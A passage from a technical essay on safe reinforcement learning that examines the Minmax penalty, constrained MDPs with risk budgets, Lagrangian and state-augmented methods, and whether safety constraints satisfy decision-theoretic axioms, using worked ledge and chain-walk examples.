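The claim about milder penalties is false, because a task that already rewards the safe outcome enough needs no penalty. If we add a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the chain-walk with $p=0$, the agent heads for the goal even without a penalty, because it gains 8 by doing so and nothing by entering the unsafe state.

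The claim fails even with the original rewards. Comparing the expected costs of the two actions directly shows that the penalty in the chain-walk has to exceed only

$$\frac{2-p}{1-p}$$

which is 2.67 at $p=0.4$, where the formula gives 10. As $p$ approaches 0.5, the formula's penalty grows without limit while the real threshold approaches 3. The reason is that the agent saves less by choosing the riskier action as the two actions become more alike, and the formula takes no account of this.

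Separately, the definition of controllability fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because $\kappa$ is then zero and the formula gives no finite penalty. This happens if the original ledge example has a second detour that is also free of falls but 11 steps long, although a penalty above 500 still keeps the robot off the ledge. Strictly, it also happens in the chain-walk, because two actions in the middle state do the same thing. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by counting only the "relevant" policies. A simple repair is to take the smallest non-zero difference. With that repair, if the range of rewards includes zero, the claim about harsher penalties follows from the gap condition.

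Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), makes a different repair. A penalty below the threshold now has to produce an unsafe policy for only some task rewards, which deals with the objection about rewarded goals. The formula now gives an upper limit on the penalty needed instead of the exact threshold, and a separate lower limit is based on the longest expected route to a safe goal. The thesis also redefines controllability as the smallest non-zero probability of finishing safely, from any state and under any policy, so two equally safe policies no longer make it zero.

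The new definition invalidates the part of the theorem that was nearly right. On the original ledge, the robot finishes safely with probability 0.99 by one route and 1 by the other, so controllability is 0.99 and the formula gives a penalty of about 10. With that penalty, the robot loses 5.1 on average on the ledge and 10 on the detour, so it takes the ledge. The penalty must still exceed 500 for the robot to prefer the detour. The proof goes wrong where it replaces the riskier policy's failure probability with 1. The chain-walk does not expose the mistake, because the riskier action there always fails more than half the time.

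The abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the idea as an algorithm supported by experiments. It omits the faulty claims without correcting them, and does not mention diameter, controllability or a bound. Experiments seem a better basis for the method, since its practical version never computed those quantities.

### Using the spread of learned values

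Computing the Minmax penalty exactly is impractical. The thesis describes a procedure that evaluates every deterministic policy, but even a grid with nine free squares and four actions has more than 260,000 such policies. Nangue Tasse also argues that the problem is NP-hard because finding the diameter involves finding a longest path, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

The practical algorithm uses a shortcut. The diameter times the lowest reward is roughly the worst total an agent could collect, and the diameter times the highest reward is roughly the best. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, so the agent can keep a record of the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far and use the difference:

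$$\bar R = V_{\min}-V_{\max}$$

After each step the agent updates the two extremes, using the reward it received and its estimate for the current state. If the step led to an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with $\bar R$. Then it learns from the step as usual. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or alter the underlying algorithm.

This shortcut sets controllability to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the agent to compensate as it learns, because accidents lower its value estimates and so increase the penalty. This may not be enough on the ledge. All state values there lie between about $-10$ and 0, so an agent with accurate estimates would arrive at a penalty of about 10 and keep using the ledge, falling once in every hundred crossings. The method is better suited to environments where recklessness usually ends in failure than to ones where it seldom does.

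### Lava, pillars and hazards

The algorithm did well in a small grid with eleven positions, including one goal and one lava position. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step. On each move it may slip and take a random action instead of the one it chose. Nangue Tasse averaged the results over 70 runs.

Without slipping, the theoretical limit on the penalty was 9.9, but the agent learned a penalty of only 1.1 and took a short path beside the lava, consistently avoiding falling in. This task needs no penalty, since even the longest path to the goal earns more than falling into the lava. With slip probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties and took a longer path on the far side of a wall. It still failed more often as slipping increased, because it starts next to the lava and may slide in before it can get away.

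Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 at a slip probability of 0.25. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty fell between the extremes, with a low failure rate and a moderate training time.

The larger experiments used Safety Gym. The researchers added their penalty to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and called the result TRPO-Minmax. They compared it with plain TRPO and two constrained methods. TRPO-Lagrangian adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the cost limit into each update. The thesis adds a third constrained method, Sauté-TRPO, which includes the remaining risk budget in the state. The thesis experiments used ten random seeds per method and a cost limit of zero,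 which had worked best of the four limits tried.

In one task a robot had to drive round a large pillar to a goal, with five levels of random noise in its movements. An episode ended on arrival, after 1,000 steps, or at a collision, which earned $-1$ in the original reward. Over about 10 million steps of training, the highest collision totals across the noise levels were roughly 1,400 for TRPO-Minmax, 3,000 for CPO, 5,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 8,000 for TRPO and 12,000 for Sauté-TRPO. These totals overstate the difference somewhat, since an agent that reaches the goal quickly fits more attempts into the same number of steps. But TRPO-Minmax also had a lower failure rate per episode than the others. In a small test of the finished policies, with three runs at each noise level, TRPO-Minmax collided in one of its 15 runs, and each of the others collided in three or four.

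At high noise, TRPO-Minmax kept its failure rate low partly by abandoning the goal. Nangue Tasse regards this as the correct priority when the robot can't reach the goal safely. This behavior matches the bottom row of the table above, and whether it is correct depends on how much reaching the goal is worth.

The thesis reports a similar pattern in four harder tasks, which involve driving to a series of goals, pushing a box, and pressing buttons among moving obstacles with two kinds of robot. TRPO-Minmax failed much less often than the other methods but earned less reward, partly because the tasks reward the robot for moving towards the goal even when hazards lie in between. The theory doesn't cover these tasks, because only unsafe states, and not goals, are terminal.

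It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the penalty and how much from its size. Around the pillar, the learned penalty reached the hundreds, while plain TRPO received $-1$ for a collision. A run of TRPO with a fixed penalty of a few hundred would have separated the two explanations, but the Safety Gym comparisons do not include one. The constrained methods were also given a limit of zero, which no policy can meet if the noise makes some collisions unavoidable.

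The method did less well when unsafe states no longer ended the episode. In the original version of the goal task, a robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues applied the Minmax penalty for each step inside a hazard and gave the constrained methods their usual limit of 25. TRPO-Minmax still had the fewest violations, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. One would expect this, because the algorithm sets the penalty to about the difference between the best and worst outcomes of a whole run, and a robot that spends ten steps crossing the corner of a hazard incurs it ten times.

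## Risk budgets, where no fixed penalty is enough

Some designers will accept a certain rate of failure even when a lower one is possible. A delivery company might accept one fall in every 200 trips, because repairing a robot now and then is cheaper than sending every robot the long way round. That is a risk budget of 0.005, and a fixed penalty can't reliably produce that failure rate, even if the designer knows every probability in the environment.

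The original ledge takes 5 steps with a 0.01 probability of a fall, and the safe detour takes 10 steps. If the robot uses the ledge on a fraction $\theta$ of its trips, it falls with probability $0.01\,\theta$, so a budget of 0.005 allows $\theta$ up to 0.5. Each crossing saves five steps, so the robot should use the ledge as often as the budget allows. It therefore tosses a fair coin at the fork and takes 7.5 steps on average.

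With a penalty of $C$, the expected total cost is

$$5\,\theta+10\,(1-\theta)+0.01\,\theta\,C\;=\;10+\theta\,(0.01\,C-5)$$

As before, the robot should always take the ledge if $C$ is below 500 and never take it if $C$ is above 500. At exactly 500, the last bracket is zero and the formula gives 10 for every mixture. The coin toss is then one of the best policies, but so is taking the ledge every time, which produces twice as many falls as the budget allows. The formula also doesn't include the budget, so a designer with a budget of 0.001 or 0.009 would get the same tie at 500.

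### Why the best policy may need a coin

The general reason lies in the geometry of constrained problems. For a policy $\pi$, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big]$$

This table of visit frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure. Both expected costs are weighted sums of its entries:

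$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\qquad J_F(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where $f(s,a)$ is $\gamma$ times the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight into an unsafe state.

A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits balance in every state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in $s$.

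The costs, the balance equations and the budget are all linear in $x$, so a CMDP with known probabilities is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The tables that satisfy the balance equations form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear cost always has a minimum at a corner, so an MDP without a separate constraint always has a deterministic optimal policy, whatever penalties its costs include.

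A risk budget makes one more flat cut through the solid. The best remaining point may be a new corner, where the cut crosses an edge between two old corners, and such a point is a mixture of two deterministic policies. In the ledge example, the solid is a line segment from "always detour" to "always ledge", and a budget of 0.005 cuts it in the middle. In a discounted problem with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes this result from Altman's book.

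The balance equations also contain the starting probabilities, which leads to another difference from ordinary MDPs. Szepesvári illustrates it with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the task reward and −1 on a second reward that represents the constraint. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must be at least 0.

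Suppose that a run starts on the left with probability $\beta$. Runs that start on the right build up a surplus of the second reward, and the agent can spend that surplus by moving when it starts on the left. If $\beta$ is at most 0.5, the surplus covers moving every time. Otherwise the agent has to stay on the left with probability

$$\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}$$

which is 0.33 when $\beta=0.6$, 0.75 when $\beta=0.8$ and 1 when $\beta=1$. An agent in the left state has the same options with the same consequences in all these cases, yet its best behaviour depends on how often it might have started somewhere else. In a penalised problem with a price $\lambda$ on the second reward, moving is worth $1-\lambda$. The agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1, always stays if it is above 1, and is indifferent at 1, whatever $\beta$ is.

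### How much a fixed penalty loses

The loss from using a fixed penalty depends on what other policies are available. Suppose the robot can again crawl along the ledge (7 steps, 0.002 probability of a fall). Under a budget of 0.005, the best policy walks on 37.5% of trips and crawls on the rest, which takes 6.25 steps on average. Any penalty between 250 and 1,500 makes the robot crawl every time. Always crawling takes 0.75 more steps per trip but causes fewer than half the falls the budget permits, so many designers would be happy with it. Without the option of crawling, the designer had to choose between breaking the budget and taking 2.5 extra steps per trip.

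A fixed penalty can be enough when the choices vary smoothly. In the earlier example of a path at an adjustable distance from the edge, the risk was $0.001+0.01(1-w)^2$ and the robot chose $1-w=250/C$. A penalty of 500 gives $w=0.5$ and a risk of 0.0035. A designer with that risk budget can meet it exactly with a fixed penalty and a deterministic policy, without ties, because each equal reduction in risk adds more task cost than the one before. But in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the best trade-offs between task cost and risk form a chain of straight segments, and most budgets fall between the ends of a segment.

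A designer might instead rule out randomising. Szepesvári observes that it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomised policies in practice, because they raise questions of accountability and explanation, for example in a self-driving car. But a fixed penalty can still fail without randomising. If we add a third route to the original ledge and detour, with 8 steps and a 0.005 probability of a fall, it is the best route for a robot that can't randomise and has a risk budget of 0.005. It beats the detour only if $C$ is below 400 and the ledge only if $C$ is above 600, so no fixed penalty selects it.

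Finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is also computationally hard in general. The proof in Szepesvári's post uses an agent that travels between $N$ cities on one-way roads and earns 1 whenever it leaves home. Under a deterministic policy, its discounted return equals $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ exactly when it comes home every $N$ steps, having visited each city once. One constraint can set this value as the minimum return and another can set it as the maximum. Checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies both constraints then means deciding whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

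### The right price leaves a tie

The theory of Lagrange multipliers seems to offer a way out, because it guarantees that there is a right price. For each price $\lambda$, work out the lowest value of the cost plus $\lambda$ times the overspend. On the ledge with a budget of 0.005 this is

$$\min_\pi\,\big[J(\pi)+\lambda\,(J_F(\pi)-0.005)\big]=\min\{\,5+0.005\,\lambda,\;\;10-0.005\,\lambda\,\}$$

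The dual function is highest at $\lambda=500$, where it equals 7.5, the cost of the coin-tossing policy. When these two values are equal, the problem has a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that they are equal for a broad class of policies, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. It concluded that solving the constrained problem and picking weights by hand give the same curve of best trade-offs.

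Every best trade-off is optimal at some penalty weight, but on a straight segment of the trade-off curve, a single weight makes every point optimal. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state that the policies that solve the constrained problem are always among those optimal at the right weight, but many other policies may be optimal at that weight too. If only one policy is optimal there, it solves the constrained problem. When only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, more than one policy must be optimal at that weight, because the penalised problem always has a deterministic optimum as well.

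Szepesvári calls the mistake of ignoring these ties the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, including always playing rock, but only the equal mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the coin toss is the only policy on the ledge that uses the budget exactly, but with a penalty of 500 it scores the same as the others.

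Massiani and colleagues give a still smaller case. An agent has one action that keeps it safe and earns nothing, and another that earns 1 and makes it fail, with a penalty $p$ one step later. The discount factor is 0.1 and the discounted risk may not exceed 0.01. A failure has a discounted weight of 0.1, so the agent should choose to fail with probability $\theta=0.1$. The penalised return is

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p)$$

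At the critical penalty of 10, the return is zero for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so an agent that never fails and one that always fails are equally good. This calculation treats the choice as a single event. If the agent faces the choice again at every step it stays safe, the best probability is 1/11, and the critical penalty is still 10. With a risk budget of zero, a fixed penalty is enough, because any penalty above 10 makes the safe action strictly better.

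In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which involves no danger, an agent moves among three places. From $R_0$ it can go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much as possible in $R_0$. If it always chooses between its two available actions with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

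No fixed weights single out the required shares of time. Suppose the designer rewards time in $R_0$ at 1, time in $R_1$ at $\lambda_1$ and time in $R_2$ at $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is half the time. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays in $R_1$ forever, and likewise for $\lambda_2$ and $R_2$. If both equal 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

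Whether a suitable penalty exists at all depends on knowing the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must perform well under the worst case in a range of possible transition probabilities. In one of its examples, the duality gap is positive and vanishes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

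### A price that keeps moving

Most constrained algorithms don't look for the price in advance. They begin with a guess and correct it after each round of experience:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\big(\hat J_F(\pi_k)-d\big)\big\}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the best policy under the current penalty $\lambda_k$, $\hat J_F(\pi_k)$ is its measured risk, and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises when the agent fails more often than the budget $d$ allows and falls when it fails less often.

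On the ledge, with $\eta=4{,}000$ and a perfectly measured risk, each round changes the penalty by 20. Starting from a penalty of 490, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Price | Route | Probability of a fall | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | Ledge | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 510 | Detour | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 490 | Ledge | 0.01 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 510 | Detour | 0 | 0.005 |

The penalty keeps crossing back and forth over 500 and never settles. Averaged over many rounds, the robot takes 7.5 steps and falls with probability 0.005, the same as the best constrained policy. A smaller step size for the penalty updates shrinks the swings in the penalty, but the robot still switches completely from one route to the other.

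The ratio of detours to ledge crossings adjusts to the budget. With a budget of 0.002, each crossing raises the penalty by 32 and each detour lowers it by 8, so the robot settles into four detours for every crossing. Unlike a fixed penalty of 500, this penalty changes over time in a way that depends on the budget.

If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, however, the robot will either always cross, at twice the permitted risk, or never cross. The usual theoretical guarantee applies instead to a mixture, where the designer stores the policy from every round and draws one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. Averaging the weights of the stored neural networks isn't a substitute, because the resulting network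 doesn't generally behave like the average of the policies.

The same averaging hides violations during learning. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation, because a round under budget can offset a round over it. On the ledge, the amounts over and under budget cancel almost exactly. The robot exceeds its budget by 0.005 in every second round, so counting only the excesses gives a total of 2.5 after 1,000 rounds, and that total keeps growing steadily. Müller and colleagues proved that a modified algorithm can make the total excess grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average violation per round tends to zero.

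How much cancellation matters depends on what the budget is for. A company that cares about its yearly repair bill loses nothing if its robots alternate between routes, because the expected number of falls is the same as if they chose by coin toss. Cancellation is much more serious if the designer will ship just one of the policies, or if each round puts different people at risk.

### Settling on one policy

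Updating the policy slowly can stop the oscillation. In the table above, the robot switches immediately to the best route for the current price. If the policy moves in small steps while the price adjusts quickly, the price can change before the policy reaches an extreme. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes the first action half the time. When the step sizes shrank faster for the policy than for the price, the probability of taking the first action converged to one half, though slowly and with oscillations. When the step sizes were swapped, it kept swinging between 0 and 1. According to the post, nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds updated the price more slowly than the policy, perhaps because this lets them reuse existing MDP algorithms unchanged. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that updating the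 policy more slowly works.

A second remedy is the entropy bonus for random choices. It was a nuisance in the zero-risk case, but here it breaks the tie. With a temperature of $\alpha$, the robot takes the ledge with probability

$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.01\lambda-5)/\alpha}}$$

so each price now has exactly one best policy, and $\theta$ falls smoothly as the price rises. A price of 500 gives the coin toss. For a budget of 0.002, which requires $\theta=0.2$, the price is about 569 at a temperature of 0.5.

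With this bonus, a fixed penalty can meet an intermediate budget. But the designer has to know the risk and length of each route to calculate the penalty, and at a low temperature a small error in it can change the agent's behavior a lot. At $\alpha=0.01$, raising the penalty from 500 to 505 reduces the use of the ledge from 50% of trips to 0.7%. A high temperature makes the agent less sensitive to such errors, but in a larger problem it also makes the agent behave randomly in every state, including the many where randomness only wastes steps.

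Lu and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with an automatically adjusted penalty weight. In their two-action test case, one action earns the reward, and a constraint requires the other at least 70% of the time. An ordinary multiplier method oscillated, while theirs settled on the correct probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. They also proved that the number of policy updates needed to bring the final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in both reward and constraint, grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier bound by Müller and colleagues, which applies only to tasks of fixed length, grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. Under that bound, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates.

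### Making the price part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it. They add the multiplier $\lambda$ to the state, so the policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ depends on both the agent's situation and the current multiplier. During training, the algorithm samples many values of the multiplier and learns the best response to each, which is ordinary penalised learning on a larger state space. After training, the policy stays fixed while the multiplier continues to follow its update rule. On the ledge, the learned rule would be "cross if the multiplier is below 500, otherwise take the detour".

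This rule doesn't need randomness, because the penalty acts as a memory. Apart from the floor at zero, it is a running total of how far the agent has gone over or under its budget. In the monitoring problem, for example, an agent that remembers its recent moves can spend exactly a third of its time in each place by repeating the cycle $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$, while an agent that sees only its current position would have to choose some moves at random.

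Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the agent's long-run average meets the constraints with probability 1 under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ limits how far a single step can stray from its target. In one experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. A standard multiplier method that keeps learning while in use can achieve the same averages in principle, but it reacts late. On the three-place problem, the multiplier for $R_1$ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds of ten steps, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000.

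*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to teams of agents. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier and treats it as part of its state. How far the team can violate its constraints depends on how much the copies differ.

The penalty must keep changing for as long as the agent operates, so the agent needs to observe its own failures. This is harmless when the constraint limits time spent in a region, but less so when it limits falls. Suppose the robot on the ledge updates its penalty after every trip, still with $\eta=4{,}000$ and a budget of 0.005. A trip without a fall lowers the penalty by 20, and a fall raises it by 3,980. If the penalty starts at zero, the robot crosses the ledge until it falls, which takes 100 trips on average. It then takes the detour for about 175 trips before returning to the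 ledge. The robot stays within its budget in the long run, as guaranteed. But the method relies on later good behaviour to compensate for each failure, so it is of little use when the first failure destroys the robot.

### Making the cost so far part of the state

A designer may want to limit what happens within each run rather than the average over many runs. A robot might, for example, be allowed 25 steps inside hazards per run. Its best action then depends on how many of those steps are left. With 20 left it can cut through the corner of a hazard, but with 2 left it should go round. A policy whose only input is the robot's position can't respond differently in these two situations.

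*Saute RL* (2022), the source of one of the methods in the pillar experiments, adds the remaining allowance to the state and gives an infinite penalty to any run that exceeds it. The result is an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms work unmodified. If each run in training starts with a random allowance, one policy learns to handle a range of limits. The constraint is strict, however, because every run has to stay within the limit.

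*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, AAAI 2024) uses a finite penalty so that some runs may exceed the limit. The state includes the cost accumulated so far. A run with total cost $D$ receives a penalty of $\lambda D$ if $D$ exceeds the limit $D_{\max}$, and no penalty otherwise. The algorithm scales up each penalty to cancel the discounting, so a late violation is penalized as heavily as an early one.

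This makes it possible to handle value-at-risk limits, which require that the probability of exceeding $D_{\max}$ be at most $\alpha$ (here a probability, not a temperature). An earlier version, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), proves that a large enough penalty always satisfies such a limit:

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{\alpha\,D_{\max}}$$

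$\Psi^*$ is the best expected reward with no constraint, and $\bar\Psi$ is the best expected reward of a policy that never exceeds the limit. A policy that never exceeds the limit incurs no penalty, so the optimal penalised policy must have an expected reward of at least $\bar\Psi$ after penalties. Its expected reward before penalties is at most $\Psi^*$, so its expected penalty is at most $\Psi^*-\bar\Psi$. Each violating run incurs a penalty of more than $\lambda D_{\max}$, so the probability of a violation is at most $(\Psi^*-\bar\Psi)/(\lambda D_{\max})$.

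A policy that satisfies the limit may still be a poor one. For the ledge, with a flat penalty $C$ for a fall, the same argument gives $C\ge 5/0.005=1{,}000$. That penalty keeps the risk below 0.005 by sending the robot on the detour every time. Another theorem in the 2023 paper shows that, if every violating run receives the same total penalty, the resulting policy is optimal for some value-at-risk limit. The penalty determines which limit, and the designer can't choose it directly. On the ledge the only possible limits are 0 and 0.01, apart from the tie at a penalty of 500. Remembering the cost so far within a trip doesn't help, because the robot has not yet fallen when it reaches the fork, so the cost there is always zero.

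An example from the 2024 paper shows the same limitation. Two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must take each route with a probability of at least 0.1 and keep the expected cost at or below 4. As Jiang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient in small steps, their method reached a safe policy at 1.1, while a Lagrangian penalty, which applies to the cost of every run, needed 2.6. Much of this difference, which they take as an advantage of their method, comes from which costs each method penalizes. Their method penalizes the full cost of 5 on the first two routes and nothing on the third. The Lagrangian method penalizes the third route too, so only the cost difference of 2 affects the choice. Under both methods, the agent favors the third route once the extra penalty on the other two exceeds their extra reward of 5.

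Both methods produce the same policy, which uses the third route 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. The best policy within the limit uses that route 50% of the time and earns 5.5. Neither penalty produces that policy except when there is a tie.

Adding the cost so far to the state also makes the problem larger. A grid with 10,000 positions and an allowance of 25 hazard steps has 260,000 combinations of position and steps used, and a cost that can take any value adds a continuous dimension. The agent needs experience at many levels of accumulated cost to learn how each should affect its behaviour. Some versions of the problem are hard even with a known model. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites hardness results and approximation methods for limits on the running cost that must hold at every step with probability 1.

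## Whether a safety constraint is a coherent preference

A constraint can lead to policies that are not uniquely optimal under any fixed penalty, such as the coin toss at the fork. This is an advantage only if a designer has good reason to want those policies. The standard test in decision theory is whether preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, that sensible preferences should meet. Anyone whose preferences meet all four provably behaves as if minimising the expected value of a single cost. Constraints fail this test, so either they express confused goals or the test is too strict for this purpose.

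### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to agents that compare lotteries over histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The axioms are as follows.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
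- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $p$, otherwise C", whatever C is.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when one can assign each history a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A cost is a utility with the sign flipped.

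An infinite penalty for falling violates continuity. A trip of five steps is better than a trip of ten, and both are better than a fall. With a finite penalty $C$ for the fall, a robot should be indifferent between a certain ten-step trip and a five-step trip with a $5/C$ chance of a fall, which is 1 in 200 when $C=1{,}000$. With an infinite penalty, there is no break-even probability. The robot should prefer the short trip if it has no chance of a fall, and the long trip if there is any chance at all.

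An infinite penalty also gives the robot no reason to prefer a 0.001 risk of falling to a 0.01 risk, because every route with some risk has an infinite expected penalty. The usual repair is a lexicographic rule, which compares the probabilities of a fall first and uses the number of steps only to break ties. This rule satisfies the other three axioms. But as with an excessive finite penalty, the robot will stand still forever if that is the only way to be certain of not falling, which few designers want. If the robot can avoid falling altogether, a large finite penalty leads to the same best policy as the lexicographic rule.

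### A mixture that beats both its parts

A risk budget above zero also violates independence. Suppose the robot prefers any plan with a risk of at most 0.005 to any plan with a higher risk, and among plans within this budget, it prefers the one with fewer steps on average. In the original example, it then prefers the detour to the ledge, which carries a risk of 0.01. Independence implies that a coin toss between the two should be worse than always taking the detour. But the robot prefers the coin toss, because its risk of 0.005 is within the budget and it takes 7.5 steps on average instead of 10. An agent that maximises expected utility can never rank a mixture above both of its parts, because the utility of the mixture is their average.

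Continuity fails on the same ledge. The coin toss is better than the detour, which is better than always crossing. But mixing even a little extra crossing into the coin toss breaks the budget and drops the plan below the detour, so there is no break-even point. Bowling and colleagues show both violations in a constrained problem with four possible histories. (Their continuity example contains a slip, since by their own table the history they treat as breaking the constraint satisfies it, but the example works with a different one of the four.)

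The coin toss also looks odd after the coin has landed. If it sends the robot to the ledge, the robot faces a risk of 0.01, twice its budget. A robot that checked its budget again would turn back, take the detour and lose the benefit of the toss. To keep that benefit, it has to treat the budget as applying only before the toss, and most of the trouble with constraints comes from this question of when they apply.

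### What the reward hypothesis requires

The four axioms guarantee a utility for each complete history, whereas the reward hypothesis is about a signal that arrives step by step. One could define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but that change might depend on everything that had happened before. Bowling and colleagues show that a fifth axiom is necessary and sufficient for the reward to depend on the latest observation and action alone. With no discounting, the axiom requires that if two histories are equally likely and one of them has to begin with some extra step, the agent be indifferent to which one it is.

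With all five axioms, the utility of a history $h$ that begins with an extra step $t$ is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that may differ from step to step.

A limit on what happens within a run can violate the fifth axiom while satisfying the others. Suppose a robot has utility $-1$ for any run with more than 25 steps inside hazards, and 0 for all others. A history with 25 hazard steps and one with none both have utility 0. Adding one hazard step at the start reduces the first to $-1$ and leaves the second at 0, but the formula gives both the same utility, whatever $r(t)$ and $\gamma(t)$ are. Including the number of hazard steps so far in the state fixes this. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variance in its total reward.

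A limit on the probability of a fall, or risk budget, conflicts with the first four axioms however much the agent remembers, because the history of one run doesn't show how likely a fall was across all possible runs. The theorem doesn't settle whether this makes a risk budget a badly formed goal or the reward hypothesis false. Which conclusion someone draws depends on whether they regard the axioms as requirements of rationality or think risk budgets are reasonable.

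### Matching the whole ranking

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate ask whether any single reward can express particular kinds of task. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks every pair of policies as the task does. They note that a weaker standard, requiring only that the reward make a chosen policy optimal, is trivial to meet for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

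They set the higher standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. On the ledge, a penalty of 1,000 makes the ten-step detour the best policy. But if the only safe route training has found so far takes 20 steps, the agent will prefer the ledge, which has an expected cost of 15. A designer with a zero risk budget would still prefer the safe route.

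Skalse and Abate prove that, by this standard, a task with several objectives reduces to a single reward only if it is equivalent to a fixed weighting of those objectives. Constrained tasks therefore don't reduce to a single reward, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The lexicographic rule and maximizing the worst-performing objective don't either.

They prove similar results for two other kinds of task. The first is risk aversion. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward can express its standard forms, in which each extra unit of return is worth less than the one before. The second kind depends on what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but to write it someone must first work out which states still have a way back. Unless the task is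 trivial, no single reward is right in every environment. Keeping out of doomed states is a task of this kind, and the penalty that achieves it depends on the system.

These proofs establish that constraints can express goals that a single reward cannot, but they don't show that those goals are sensible. The best-known argument that such goals are not sensible comes from a dispute in operations research.

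### Blau's dilemma

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), R. A. Blau considered chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome. Blau gave an example in which a decision maker under such a constraint was worse off with free information, and worse off still if the information was perfect.

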